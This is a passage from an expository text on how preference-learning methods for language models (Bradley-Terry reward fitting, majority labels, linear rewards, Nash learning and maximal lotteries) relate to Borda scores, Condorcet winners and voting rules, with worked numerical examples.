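| | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| prefer y1 to y2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| prefer y3 to y1 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| prefer y3 to y2 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

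Response y3 is the Condorcet winner, and three of the five judges rank it first. But the model gives y1 the highest reward and predicts that y1 beats y3 58% of the time, while y1's actual win rate is 40%.

No BTL model can match these judges' preferences. Since y3 beats y1 and y2 by the same margin, y1 and y2 would need equal strengths, yet every judge prefers y1 to y2. The fit balances these two constraints by moving y1 up and y2 down, which puts y1 above y3.

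### Why the rewards follow the Borda scores

Suppose we draw the two options for each comparison independently from the same distribution, in which option x has probability D(x). We collect unlimited comparisons and let every option have any reward. Fitting the model means choosing the rewards that make the judgements most probable, or equivalently, that minimise the *logistic loss*

L(r) = −Σ D(x) D(z) p(x,z) ln σ(r(x) − r(z))

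where σ is the logistic curve and the sum runs over all ordered pairs x, z. (If we draw the same option twice, we count it as a tie, so p(x,x) = 1/2.)

For a single pair, let d = r(x) − r(z). The pair contributes

−D(x) D(z) [p(x,z) ln σ(d) + p(z,x) ln σ(−d)]

to the loss. The slope of ln σ(d) is 1 − σ(d), and the slope of ln σ(−d) is −σ(d). As r(x) rises, the contribution therefore changes at the rate

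D(x) D(z) [σ(d) − p(x,z)]

At the minimum, these rates must add up to zero over all z. Dividing by D(x) gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(x) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) p(x,z)

The right side is the Borda score of x, and the left side is the average win rate the fitted model predicts for x. The model therefore matches every option's average win rate, even if its predictions for individual pairs are all wrong. In the five-judge example, y1 wins 100% of its comparisons against one option and 40% against the other, while the model predicts 82% and 58%, and both average 70%.

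Let f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)), which is strictly increasing in t. By the equation, the Borda score of x is f(r(x)). Since f is the same for every option, the rewards rank the options in the same order as their Borda scores.

Zermelo found the equation for the averages, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo and several later authors assumed that the data came from a BTL model. Lowell Anderson and colleagues stated the general link with Borda scores in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to language-model training. They stress that the link holds whatever causes the judgements to vary, such as differences between judges, errors, or a dataset that mixes two criteria. In one dataset published by Anthropic, for example, some comparisons were about helpfulness and others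 about harmlessness.

The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum. If one option wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as that option's reward grows, so no finite reward minimises it. The usual remedy is to add a small penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(x)², for large rewards. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that if all options are equally likely to appear, the penalty only adds a term proportional to r(x) to the left side of the equation. The left side still rises with the reward, so the fit still ranks options by Borda score.

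### How far the winner can fall

A Condorcet winner cannot have the lowest fitted reward. It wins more than half of its comparisons on average, so the fitted model must also predict an average above one half. The model would predict an average of at most one half for an option with the lowest reward.

A Condorcet winner can come second to last in the fitted ranking. Suppose an option beats each of four rivals 51% of the time, and three of these rivals are evenly matched and always beat the fourth. Each of the three has a Borda score of 0.62, compared with 0.51 for the Condorcet winner.

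Large margins prevent this. If all n options are equally likely to appear, a Condorcet winner that beats every rival with probability above (n − 1)/n must have the highest Borda score, even if its closest competitor always beats all the other options. The threshold is 94% for 16 options and 67% for three, which is why a 60% majority wasn't enough for y3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three judges who favour y3 pretended to prefer y2 to y1, the Borda score of y1 would fall from 0.70 to 0.40, and y3 would come first with 0.60.

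### Fitting a cycle

The two BTL groups described earlier, which make up 60% and 40% of the population, together produce a cycle with p(a,b) = p(b,c) = 0.559 and p(a,c) = 0.472. The Borda scores are 0.515 for a, 0.500 for b and 0.485 for c. Fitting one BTL model to the whole population gives them rewards of 0.04, 0 and −0.04 respectively, so the model ranks a above c even though c beats a.

The cycle cannot be detected from these rewards. They would perfectly fit a different population in which 51% prefer a to b, 51% prefer b to c and 52% prefer a to c, making a the Condorcet winner.

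We can strengthen a cycle without changing the fit. If we add the same amount to p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a), each option gains against one rival what it loses against the other. When all three options are equally likely to appear, no Borda score changes, so no reward changes. In the three-judge cycle, where every majority is 2/3, all three rewards are equal, as they would be if the judges had tossed coins.

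The pairwise votes can reveal the cycle only if each pair is judged several times, because a single judgement can't show that a prediction of 52% should have been 47%.

A Bradley-Terry fit to cyclic data can still rank the Condorcet winner first. In the four-response table from Liu and colleagues, y4 beats the other three responses, which form a cycle. It also has the highest Borda score, so the fit gives it the highest reward.

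### The ranking depends on which options appear

Since a Borda score is an average over rivals, it depends on how often each rival appears. In the five-judge example, let q be the share of y2 among the responses we draw. Against y2, y1 wins 40 percentage points more often than y3 does. Against y1 or y3, it wins 10 points less often, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. The lead of y1 over y3 in Borda score is therefore

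0.4q − 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5q − 0.1

This is positive only if q is above 1/5. The judges' preferences between y1 and y3 never change, but which of them has the higher reward depends on how often a third response appears.

Near-copies of a response can change these shares. If we add three slightly reworded versions of y1 and draw all six responses equally often, the share of y2 falls from 1/3 to 1/6, and y3 replaces y1 in first place.

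Procaccia and colleagues use a similar example to prove that ordinary reward learning is sensitive to near-copies. Their population prefers a to b with probability 0.64, b to c with 0.64, and c to a with 0.55, so its preferences form a cycle. They then add an exact copy of c.

| | Average win rate before | Average win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| c | 0.47 | 0.48 |

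These averages also count an option's comparison with itself as a tie. The copy is another rival that option b usually beats and option a usually loses to, so b overtakes a.

They also tested this on text. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of judge who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance received the highest average reward in the original dataset, but descriptions about art did after the researchers added near-copies. They designed this case to show the effect and say it does not indicate how common the problem is in practice.

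Their solution gives less weight to responses that resemble others. The weight of a response is the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, so adding a near-copy mostly divides the original's weight between the two. In the Paris test, adding the copies hardly changed the weighted rewards. The method requires a measure of distance between texts, and Halpern and colleagues note that the result depends on the measure developers choose.

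Weighting makes the reward less arbitrary but doesn't make it follow the majority. If y1, y2 and y3 each represent a third of the possible responses, y1 still comes first.

All of this assumes we draw the two options independently. If some pairs appear more often than they would under independent draws, options are compared with different mixtures of rivals, and the rewards may not follow any single set of Borda scores. In the five-judge example, y3 comes first if the judges compare it with y1 more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) credits Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues with the first proof that a BTL fit can contradict a consistent majority ranking. That proof also relied on unequal numbers of comparisons.

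### Fitting majority labels instead

We can make the fit follow the majority by replacing each pairwise probability above one half with 1 and each one below it with 0 before fitting. The proof above holds for any table, and an option's average in the new table is the share of contests it wins. The fit therefore follows *Copeland's rule*, which ranks options by the number of contests they win, as Llull's earliest procedure did.

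A Condorcet winner must come first under this rule. In the five-judge example, y3 wins two contests, y1 wins one and y2 wins none. If there are no ties or cycles, the rewards reproduce the whole majority ranking. Adding near-copies of other options can't displace a Condorcet winner, as long as it beats the copies too.

Xiao and colleagues prove these results for language-model rewards and recommend the method whenever several people judge each pair. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent developers already reduce judgements to majority labels before fitting.

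Majority labels have three drawbacks:

- They discard the margins.
- A Condorcet winner never loses a labelled comparison, so its reward has no finite best value without a penalty.
- Labels from small panels are often wrong. If a different panel of five people from the five-judge population labels each pair, y3 wins both of its contests only 47% of the time. With 101 people per panel, it does so about 96% of the time.

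Majority labels don't resolve a cycle of three. Each option wins one comparison and loses one, so all three get the same reward. This avoids ranking a above c when the majority prefers c, but the equal rewards make the judges look indifferent among the three options.

### When one person judges each pair

Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary reward learning may already favour the Condorcet winner. They assume that exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, though different people may judge different pairs. The observed share of judges who prefer one response to the other is then 0 or 1, so each label is already the majority label for its pair. Under this assumption, they prove that the fit gives the highest reward to the Condorcet winner, if there is one. They offer this as an explanation of why reward learning works well in practice.

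But this theorem is about the winner in the dataset, which may not be the winner in the population. Suppose the five-judge example describes a large population, and one randomly chosen person judges each pair. Everyone prefers y1 to y2, so only the two comparisons with y3 can vary.

| Result in the dataset | Probability |
|---|---|
| y1 beats both others | 40% |
| y3 beats both others | 36% |
| The three responses form a cycle | 24% |

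The assumption holds exactly in this case, but the population's Condorcet winner comes first less often than y1 does.

The assumption that every pair is judged once is only partly realistic. Judging a pair only once is common because further judgements cost money, but judging every pair is less common. Procaccia and colleagues describe a practice in which a language model writes two new responses for each judgement, so each response appears in only one comparison. Xiao and colleagues cite a procedure OpenAI described in 2022, in which a labeller ranks four to nine responses to a prompt. The ranking covers every pair, but if one person ranks all the responses, the Condorcet winner in the dataset is just that person's favourite.

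The theorem also assumes that every response can have its own reward. Real reward models are neural networks that score all responses with the same parameters, so they can combine judgements of similar responses to similar prompts. If 60% of those judgements go one way and 40% the other, the network will tend to learn a probability near 60% rather than a separate 0 or 1 for each pair. More data would then bring the rewards closer to the Borda ranking again, even if nobody judged any pair twice. Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities in current practice largely incidental, because it results from limits on cost.

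### When rewards must follow a formula

Sharing parameters creates another problem. The simplest model that shares them is a *linear reward*, where each response has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Developers fit the weights, then use them to compute the reward of any new response.

Linear rewards can't produce every ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with one feature equal to 0 for a, 1 for b and 2 for c. A positive weight ranks them c, b, a and a negative weight ranks them a, b, c, so no weight produces any of the other four rankings.

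Another of their examples has one judge and four responses:

| Judge's ranking | Feature |
|---|---|
| 1st | −1 |
| 2nd | −2 |
| 3rd | 60 |
| 4th | −3 |

A positive weight orders four of the six pairs correctly, and a negative weight only two. Yet fitting a BTL model gives a negative weight, so the judge's least favourite response gets the highest reward. The response with a feature value of 60 loses two comparisons and wins one, each against a response whose feature value differs by about 60. The two defeats outweigh all the other comparisons because the loss function penalises large errors more than small ones.

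In that example, no linear reward could have matched the judge. Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that fitting can fail even when a suitable reward exists. In their model, each judge's ranking matches some linear reward. If all the judges prefer one response to another, each of those rewards ranks the pair correctly, but a linear reward fitted to all the judges together may reverse it. This reversal can happen with the logistic loss and a wide class of similar losses. If the reward doesn't have to be linear, the reversal can't happen under the conditions of the Borda theorem, because a response that everyone prefers to another always has the higher Borda score. Nasipuri and colleagues report that a 2026 paper by Hollender and Kraiczy extends the problem to polynomial rewards of limited degree.

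Majority labels don't solve this. Ge and colleagues showed that when rewards must be linear, no rule that uses only the majority relation always respects unanimous preferences. They proposed a rule that fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, skipping a response for a position if no linear reward can put it there without violating a unanimous preference.

Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each response have its own correction, or *slack*, in addition to the linear part. In their one-feature example, a weight of 1 and a slack of 1.001 for b give the ranking b, c, a, which was impossible before. Their method works as follows:

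1. List every pair on which a majority agrees.
2. If the majorities form cycles, remove enough pairs to break them, but never a unanimous one.
3. Find the weights and corrections that order all the remaining pairs correctly by a fixed margin, with the smallest total correction.

The resulting rewards are consistent with every unanimous preference and give a Condorcet winner the highest reward whenever there is one. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so none of its wins can be part of a cycle, and none has to be removed.

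The guarantee applies only to responses in the dataset. A new response has no correction, so developers have to use the linear part alone, which can still be wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore developed a second version that also penalises errors in the linear part. They tested it on 500 sets of four statements written by a language model, where five people had ranked each set.

| | Majority preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed |
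|---|---|---|
| Linear BTL | 22.7% | 2.2% |
| New method, linear part only | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The first column excludes unanimous preferences. The improvement is large, but the researchers measured these errors on the same preferences they used to fit the rewards. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, the new rewards may be overfitted, so the test doesn't show that they would also be better for new statements.

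### From a small reward gap to a large change in output

Training a language model on these rewards can magnify small errors. With ideal training and the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the probability of a response y becomes proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(β r(y))

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that the original model produces each response a third of the time. Using the rewards fitted above, training changes the probabilities to:

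| β | Five judges: y1, y2, y3 | Cycle: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51%, 11%, 38% | 35%, 33%, 32% |
| 10 | 95%, 0%, 5% | 47%, 32%, 21% |
| 100 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 98%, 2%, 0% |

With β = 100, the model gives answer a 98% of the time, although a's reward is only 0.04 higher than b's and most people prefer c to a. Liu and colleagues note that the penalty is usually small in practice. As the penalty approaches zero, the model gives only the response with the highest reward, whether or not that response is a Condorcet winner.

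Training also changes which responses appear in later comparisons. In the five-judge example with β = 1, the share of y2 falls from 33% to 11%, which is below the threshold of 1/5. If developers collect new comparisons between the trained model's responses and fit the rewards again, y3 will get the highest reward, even though the judges' preferences have not changed.

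## What can be chosen when no option beats every other?

When there is no Condorcet winner, a natural first step is to narrow the choice to the top cycle, the smallest set of options whose members all beat every option outside it. Without ties, the top cycle always contains at least three options. To pick one, a group can overrule some of its majorities until one option is left, or choose at random.

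### Dividing the options into tiers

A list without ties divides into tiers in exactly one way, with the top cycle as the highest tier. If every option in group S beats every option outside S, and the same is true of group T, then one group must contain the other. Otherwise, an option found only in S would both beat and lose to an option found only in T. All such groups are therefore nested, from the top cycle up to the full list, and each tier consists of the options that one group adds to the next smaller one.

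Liu and colleagues prove that each tier with several members has a cycle running through all of them. They start with a cycle to which no other option can be added. Suppose an option x outside the cycle beats some of its members and loses to others. Then somewhere in the cycle, an option that beats x comes just before one that x beats, so x could be inserted between them, contradicting the assumption that nothing can be added. Every option outside the cycle therefore beats all of its members or loses to all of them, so it belongs to a different tier.

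A choice outside the top cycle is hard to defend. Every member of the top cycle beats it, and no series of majority votes leads from a member back to it, because nothing outside the top cycle beats anything inside. If the group instead chooses a member x and a majority prefers y, the supporters of x can always point to a series of majority votes that leads from y back to x.

Being in the top cycle is a weak recommendation, though. Suppose three judges rank four options abcd, bcda and cdab. All three prefer c to d, but a majority prefers d to a, a to b and b to c, so d is in the top cycle. On a long list, the top cycle may exclude almost nothing. Liu and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that the chance of the top cycle containing every response approaches 1 as the number of responses ranked by a small panel grows.

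### Rules that still name one option

Several voting rules choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and name an option even if there isn't. They can disagree, as in a population with these pairwise probabilities:

| | against a | against b | against c | against d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| b | 0.42 | – | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| c | 0.44 | 0.43 | – | 0.54 |
| d | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.46 | – |

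Here a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, and d beats a, so all four options are in the top cycle. The table satisfies every triangle inequality, so it could come from judges with consistent rankings.

| Rule | What it does | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | counts wins and ignores margins | a and b tie |
| Minimax | finds the option whose worst defeat is smallest | c |
| Ranked pairs | accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle | b |
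| Schulze | compares the strongest chains of majorities between options | b |
| Kemeny | finds the ranking that overrules the smallest total of majority leads | a |

Copeland's rule doesn't break the cycle, because options a and b each win two contests and therefore tie.

Under minimax, c wins because its worst defeat, at 57%, is smaller than those of a (60%, against d), b (58%) and d (62%), even though c beats only one other option.

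Ranked pairs accepts b over d (62%) and then d over a (60%). It skips a over b (58%) because that would complete a cycle. It then accepts b over c and a over c, and skips c over d, which would also complete a cycle. The ranking is b, d, a, c.

Schulze's method measures the strength of a chain by its weakest majority. The chain from b to d to a has a strength of 60%, while the strongest chain from a to b has a strength of 58%, so b ranks ahead of a. b also ranks ahead of c and d.

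Kemeny's rule gives the ranking a, b, c, d. This ranking overrules only one majority, the 60% who prefer d to a, whose lead is 20 percentage points. The ranked-pairs order overrules two smaller majorities, but their leads of 16 and 8 points add up to 24.

Todd and Volić add another rule, BallotRank, based on PageRank, a method for ranking web pages. An imaginary walker repeatedly moves from an option to one that beats it, favouring larger margins, and stays slightly longer at options with big wins. The rule ranks options by the time the walker spends at each. Without PageRank's occasional random jumps, a comes first in this example, very narrowly ahead of d.

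With only three options, minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze and Kemeny always choose the same winner, because each overrules the narrowest majority in the cycle. In the population made up of two BTL groups, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a with only 53%, so all four methods choose a.

Minimax has a serious flaw on longer lists, where it can choose an option that every other option beats. Suppose we add an option e that loses to each of the other four by 51% to 49%. Its worst defeat is smaller than any other option's worst defeat, so minimax chooses e. The other four rules in the table never choose an option outside the top cycle.

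The best argument for overruling small majorities is that they are the most likely to be wrong. Condorcet assumed that judges are all trying to find one right answer, and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right on every pair. Under these assumptions, Kemeny's rule returns the most probable ranking. The argument is weak when the judges want different things, because the rule then overrules the 60% who prefer d to a only to get a ranking with the least total disagreement with the judges' pairwise preferences.

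### Choosing at random

A maximal lottery is a random choice that no other random choice beats on average. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn's work in 1984 made it better known.

We can describe a maximal lottery as the best way to play a game. Two players each name an option without knowing what the other will name. If they name x and y, the player who named x receives the lead of x over y,

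m(x,y) = p(x,y) − p(y,x)

from the other player. (If m is negative, the payment goes the other way.) In a cycle, a player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices, so it is better to randomise. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal way to randomise exists. Because the game is the same for both players, an optimal strategy at least breaks even against any opponent. If q(x) is the probability of naming x, this means that

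Σ q(x) m(x,y) ≥ 0 for every option y

where the sum runs over all x. Any q that satisfies this condition is a maximal lottery. If an odd number of judges each give a strict ranking, there is exactly one.

Suppose a beats b with lead u, b beats c with lead v, and c beats a with lead w. The three conditions are:

- against a: w q(c) − u q(b) ≥ 0
- against b: u q(a) − v q(c) ≥ 0
- against c: v q(b) − w q(a) ≥ 0

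If we multiply the left sides by v, w and u respectively and add them, everything cancels. A weighted sum of three non-negative numbers can be zero only if all three are zero, so

q(a) : q(b) : q(c) = v : w : u

The lottery chooses each option with probability proportional to the lead between the other two. In the population of two BTL groups, p(a,b) and p(b,c) are 0.559 and p(c,a) is about 0.528. The leads are 0.117, 0.117 and 0.057, so the lottery chooses a with probability 0.40, b with 0.20 and c with 0.40. The rules that disregard the narrowest majority, here c's over a, would always choose a.

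These probabilities don't measure how many judges support each option. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) gives the lottery for a population in which every judge holds one of the rankings abc, bca or cab. If 45% of judges hold the first ranking, 35% the second and 20% the third, the lottery picks option a with probability 60%, b with 10% and c with 30%. Option c is three times as likely to be picked as b, although fewer judges rank it first.

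Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the other options' probabilities. If we add a copy of c to the two-group example, the two copies share c's 40%, and the probabilities of a and b stay the same. But when we fit a reward, adding a copy of one option can change the order of two others.

### When the lottery settles on one option

Without ties, a maximal lottery chooses an option with certainty exactly when that option is the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner has a positive lead over every other option, so always choosing it meets the condition for a maximal lottery. Conversely, if always choosing x meets the condition, no option beats x, and because there are no ties, x beats every other option.

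When there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is the one that always chooses it. Any lottery that sometimes chose another option would lose to the winner on average. Liu and colleagues prove this in game-theoretic terms, where a maximal lottery is a *Nash equilibrium* strategy. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A maximal lottery also never chooses anything outside the top cycle. If a lottery sometimes did, we could compare it with a second lottery that keeps only its top-cycle options, in the same proportions. The second would break even against the top-cycle part of the first and beat the rest, so the first would not be maximal. (If the first lottery contained no top-cycle options at all, any of them would beat it.)

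But the lottery may leave out part of the top cycle. In the four-option table above, the maximal lottery chooses a with probability 40%, b with 33% and d with 27%. On average, it ties with each of these and beats c by 7 percentage points, so it never chooses c, even though c is in the top cycle and wins under minimax. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which every majority is two-thirds. They consider such omissions a weakness because the lottery doesn't reflect some people's preferences.

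Some omissions are desirable, though. If everyone prefers c to d, as with the three judges who ranked abcd, bcda and cdab, a maximal lottery never chooses d:

1. Anyone who prefers d to some other option also prefers c to it, so c does at least as well as d against everything.
2. A maximal lottery breaks even against every option it uses. It has no lead over itself on average, and it never has a negative lead over any option, so all its leads over the options it uses must be zero.
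3. If it used d, then c would do strictly better against it than d does, and so would beat it. This is impossible for a maximal lottery.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model chooses its responses at random, so we can treat it as a lottery. Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea in 2024 to develop *Nash learning from human feedback*. Developers first train a preference model, usually a neural network, that reads a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. They then train the language model so that its responses win at least half the time on average against those of any competitor. Halpern and colleagues group this method with others that never reduce preferences to a single reward, and say it has the best possible welfare guarantees.

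Nobody can list every response and solve the game directly, so developers compare the model's responses with each other or with those of earlier versions, and train the model to make the winning responses more likely. When preferences form a cycle, the model can keep shifting from one response to the next, because as a response becomes common, the one that beats it wins more often. Later methods, including COMAL, are designed to make the final model converge.

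As in ordinary reward training, there is usually a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Let τ be the strength of the penalty. In equilibrium, the probability of a response y is proportional to

(original probability of y) × e^(B(y)/τ)

where B(y) is the average probability that people prefer y to a response from the trained model. This is a Borda score measured against the model's own current responses. Ordinary reward training uses Borda scores against whatever responses were in the dataset. Nash learning in effect updates the scores until they match the responses the model now gives.

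The table shows the equilibrium for the two-group cycle and for the five-judge example, where y3 is the Condorcet winner but a BTL fit scores y1 higher. The starting model produces each response a third of the time.

| Penalty τ | Five judges: y1, y2, y3 | Cycle: a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37%, 27%, 36% | 34%, 33%, 33% |
| 0.1 | 31%, 5%, 64% | 37%, 32%, 31% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 44%, 21%, 35% |
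| none | 0%, 0%, 100% | 40%, 20%, 40% |

A strong penalty can therefore still put y1 ahead of the Condorcet winner. It does so whenever y2 makes up more than a fifth of the model's responses, the same threshold as in the BTL fit. As the penalty weakens, y2 becomes rarer and y3 becomes the most common response. In the cycle, the model approaches the maximal lottery, whereas training on a fitted reward with a weak penalty made it give response a 98% of the time.

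With any penalty, however small, every response the starting model might give keeps some probability. The equilibrium is also unique, even if there are ties.

### When the preference estimates are wrong

In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study how accurate the preference model has to be. They leave out the penalty and assume that no two different responses tie. For Nash learning to choose the Condorcet winner, the preference model only has to put the right option ahead in every pair and treat two copies of the same response as a tie, even if every margin is wrong.

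Shi and colleagues prove that staying inside the top cycle also requires the estimates of p(x,y) and p(y,x) to add up to 1, assuming that the estimate varies continuously with the true probability near one half. A neural network can violate this condition because its answer may depend on the order in which the two responses appear. Shi and colleagues note that several preference models in use don't guarantee this condition.

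For example, suppose that y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle with majorities of 60%, and each beats y4 with 51%. The preference model estimates the first-listed response's chance of winning as 0.55 when it is the 60% favourite and 0.30 when it is the 40% underdog, but its estimates for contests with y4 are exactly right. Against an equal mixture of y1, y2 and y3, each of those three appears to win (0.50 + 0.55 + 0.30)/3 = 45% of the time, while y4 wins 49%. The solution computed from these estimates is to give y4 every time, although y4 loses to all the others and the model has every majority right. Developers can avoid this by querying the model with each pair in both orders and averaging p(x,y) with 1 − p(y,x).

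Even with symmetrical estimates, a small error can have a large effect near a tie. In the two-group cycle, as c's lead over a shrinks towards zero, the lottery approaches an equal split between a and c. If a then takes the lead, it becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps from about 50% to 100%.

A penalty smooths out this jump. *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses maximal lotteries to choose the best language models for a given kind of prompt. It shows that, with a suitable penalty, the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to the error in the table of leads, though a weaker penalty allows more movement. The paper also corrects the estimated leads for users having seen only some of the models on each kind of prompt.

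Liu and colleagues recommend Nash learning partly because it preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer one response to every alternative, the unpenalised model always gives that response. One might instead want it to give each response with a probability proportional to its BTL strength, so that a 51–49 split between two responses produced them 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth payoff calculated only from the preference between two responses can achieve this for every number of possible responses. A payoff that also depends on that number can, but for a language model the number is enormous and unknown. Adding a suitable term to ordinary reward training can achieve it too, if the BTL model holds.

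### Models that can represent a cycle

Nash learning can respond to a cycle only if the preference model can represent one. A network that takes both responses as input together can represent any table of pairwise probabilities. A simpler model gives each option two numbers instead of one, as in the model that Bertrand and colleagues fitted to chess and StarCraft.

*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) treats these two numbers, x and v, as an arrow in a plane. The model's log-odds of i over j, x(i)v(j) − v(i)x(j), are positive if j's arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i's. Three options whose arrows are spread evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle. In the BTL model, every v is 1, so all the arrows point into the upper half of the plane and no cycle is possible.

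Two numbers per option can fit any table of three options without 0s and 1s, but not every table of four. Liu, Chen and Yan found that when such a model does fit, there is a fast way to find the most probable ranking. This is Kemeny's ranking with each majority weighted by its log-odds. For tables in general, no fast exact method is known. Their method has three steps:

1. Add an extra arrow that makes all the arrows sum to zero.
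2. Sort the arrows by direction, anticlockwise.
3. Starting just after the extra arrow, read off the options in order.

The arrows form a closed polygon when placed end to end. Twice its area equals the sum of the log-odds of each option over every option ranked below it, and the area is largest when the edges always turn in the same direction.

The most probable ranking may overrule more majorities than necessary. In one example with six majorities, a ranking that overrules two of the smaller ones is more probable than a ranking that overrules only the largest.

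They tested the method on scores that language-model judges had given to the responses of 63 other models. Each of the 3,600 test cases covered one judge, seven models of similar ability and five questions. Majorities over the five questions formed a cycle in 35% of cases. A judge gave each response a single score, which rules out a cycle on any one question, so these cycles are not evidence that the judges contradicted themselves. The five questions acted like five voters with different rankings, and so few voters can easily produce a cycle by chance.

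In the cyclic cases, the new method's ranking fell short of the best possible one by 5.5% of the total log-odds, compared with 9.9% for a Borda-style ranking. Over all the cases, Copeland's rule did slightly better than the new method. Fitting the model, which uses two numbers per option, usually removed the cycle. Only 103 of the 1,249 cyclic cases still had one in the fitted model.

### Objections to randomising

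Pásztor and colleagues object to random answers where people need consistency. Two users who ask the same question may get different answers, and so may one user who asks twice. In an election, drawing once and keeping the result solves this problem. A developer could do the same for each prompt, but then everyone would get an answer that a majority would replace with another. Randomising every answer doesn't avoid this either, because the lottery only ensures that no alternative has an advantage before the draw. After the draw, most people still prefer some other option to the result.

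A more surprising objection is that gaining support can make an option less likely to be chosen. In the three-option formula, a larger lead of a over b increases the probability of c. If a's lead over b in the two-group cycle doubled from 0.117 to 0.235, a's probability would fall from 40% to 29%, and c's would rise from 40% to 57%. This makes sense in the game, because b is the only option that beats c, and b has become a worse choice. It is harder to justify to the people who changed their minds in favour of a, even though a remains about twice as likely as b, so b doesn't gain at a's expense.

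Pásztor and colleagues propose a game in which one model gives a response and a second model then tries to give a better one. The first model gains nothing by randomising, because its opponent sees the actual response before replying. Without a penalty, its best strategy is to give the response that does best against its own strongest rival. This is the minimax rule, so the first model can choose a response outside the top cycle, like option e above.

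The second model partly makes up for this because it is meant to improve on the first model's response. In the experiments, its responses beat those of models trained with a reward or with Nash learning, while the first model did about as well as Nash learning. The comparison isn't entirely even because each improved response takes two attempts.

Taking turns is most useful when a user can reject an answer and ask for another. If a third of users hold each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, a model that always replies with the option that beats the last one will go from a to c to b, so every user sees their favourite within three attempts. With independent draws from the maximal lottery, which gives each option a third of the time, seeing all three would take 5.5 attempts on average.

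## Should a Condorcet winner be chosen when there is one?

Ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule and maximal lotteries all choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Borda's rule and a Bradley-Terry fit, which ranks options by Borda score, sometimes don't. Theorists have disagreed since the eighteenth century about whether this is a fault. The Condorcet winner is easiest to defend when everyone's vote should count equally and the group needs a single option. The case for it is weaker if some people care much more than others, or if different people can have different options.

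### Peter, Paul and Jack

If a group passes over its Condorcet winner, it overrules a majority that would rather have had the winner. Choosing the winner overrules no majority that involves it, and weaker options can't spoil its victory. Condorcet argued that weaker options should have no influence with an example of 81 voters, which Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, reproduces:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
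|---|---|
| 30 | Peter, Paul, Jack |
| 1 | Peter, Jack, Paul |
| 29 | Paul, Peter, Jack |
| 10 | Paul, Jack, Peter |
| 10 | Jack, Peter, Paul |
| 1 | Jack, Paul, Peter |

Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so he is the Condorcet winner. But Paul beats Jack by 69 to 12, which gives Paul a Borda score of 0.67 against Peter's 0.62. Paul also has 39 first places and 31 second places, while Peter has 31 and 39, and each has 11 last places. Any rule that awards more points for higher places therefore elects Paul.

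Condorcet objected that how voters ranked Jack was deciding the contest between Peter and Paul. Of the 39 voters who put Peter second, ten had Jack first and so preferred Peter to Paul. Only one of the 31 who put Paul second preferred Paul to Peter. If Jack withdrew, Borda's rule would elect Peter instead of Paul.

Young gives a more extreme case with 100 voters. Borda's rule ranks three options in the order b, a, c. Adding three more options, each of which loses to a, b and c, reverses the order of the original three to c, a, b. Option a is the Condorcet winner on both lists. Under Borda's rule, supporters of c would have a reason to nominate candidates who can't win.

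The American mathematician Donald Saari has defended the Borda count by removing groups of voters whose preferences cancel out. In Condorcet's example, ten voters with each of the rankings Peter–Paul–Jack, Paul–Jack–Peter and Jack–Peter–Paul form a cycle in which the three candidates are placed symmetrically. Three more voters form the reverse cycle. If we count these 33 voters as a tie, 48 remain, and they prefer Paul to Peter by 28 to 20. Peter wins the full vote only because 21 of the 33 rank him above Paul. A supporter of Condorcet can reply that those 21 people do prefer Peter to Paul, and that their votes cancel out only if Jack is a serious candidate.

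### What may count besides the direct comparison

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that a group's order of two options should depend only on how each voter orders those two. He called this *independence of irrelevant alternatives* and proved that no rule for ranking three or more options can meet both this condition and a few other basic requirements, unless one voter dictates the result. Both sides of the dispute have since weakened the condition in different ways.

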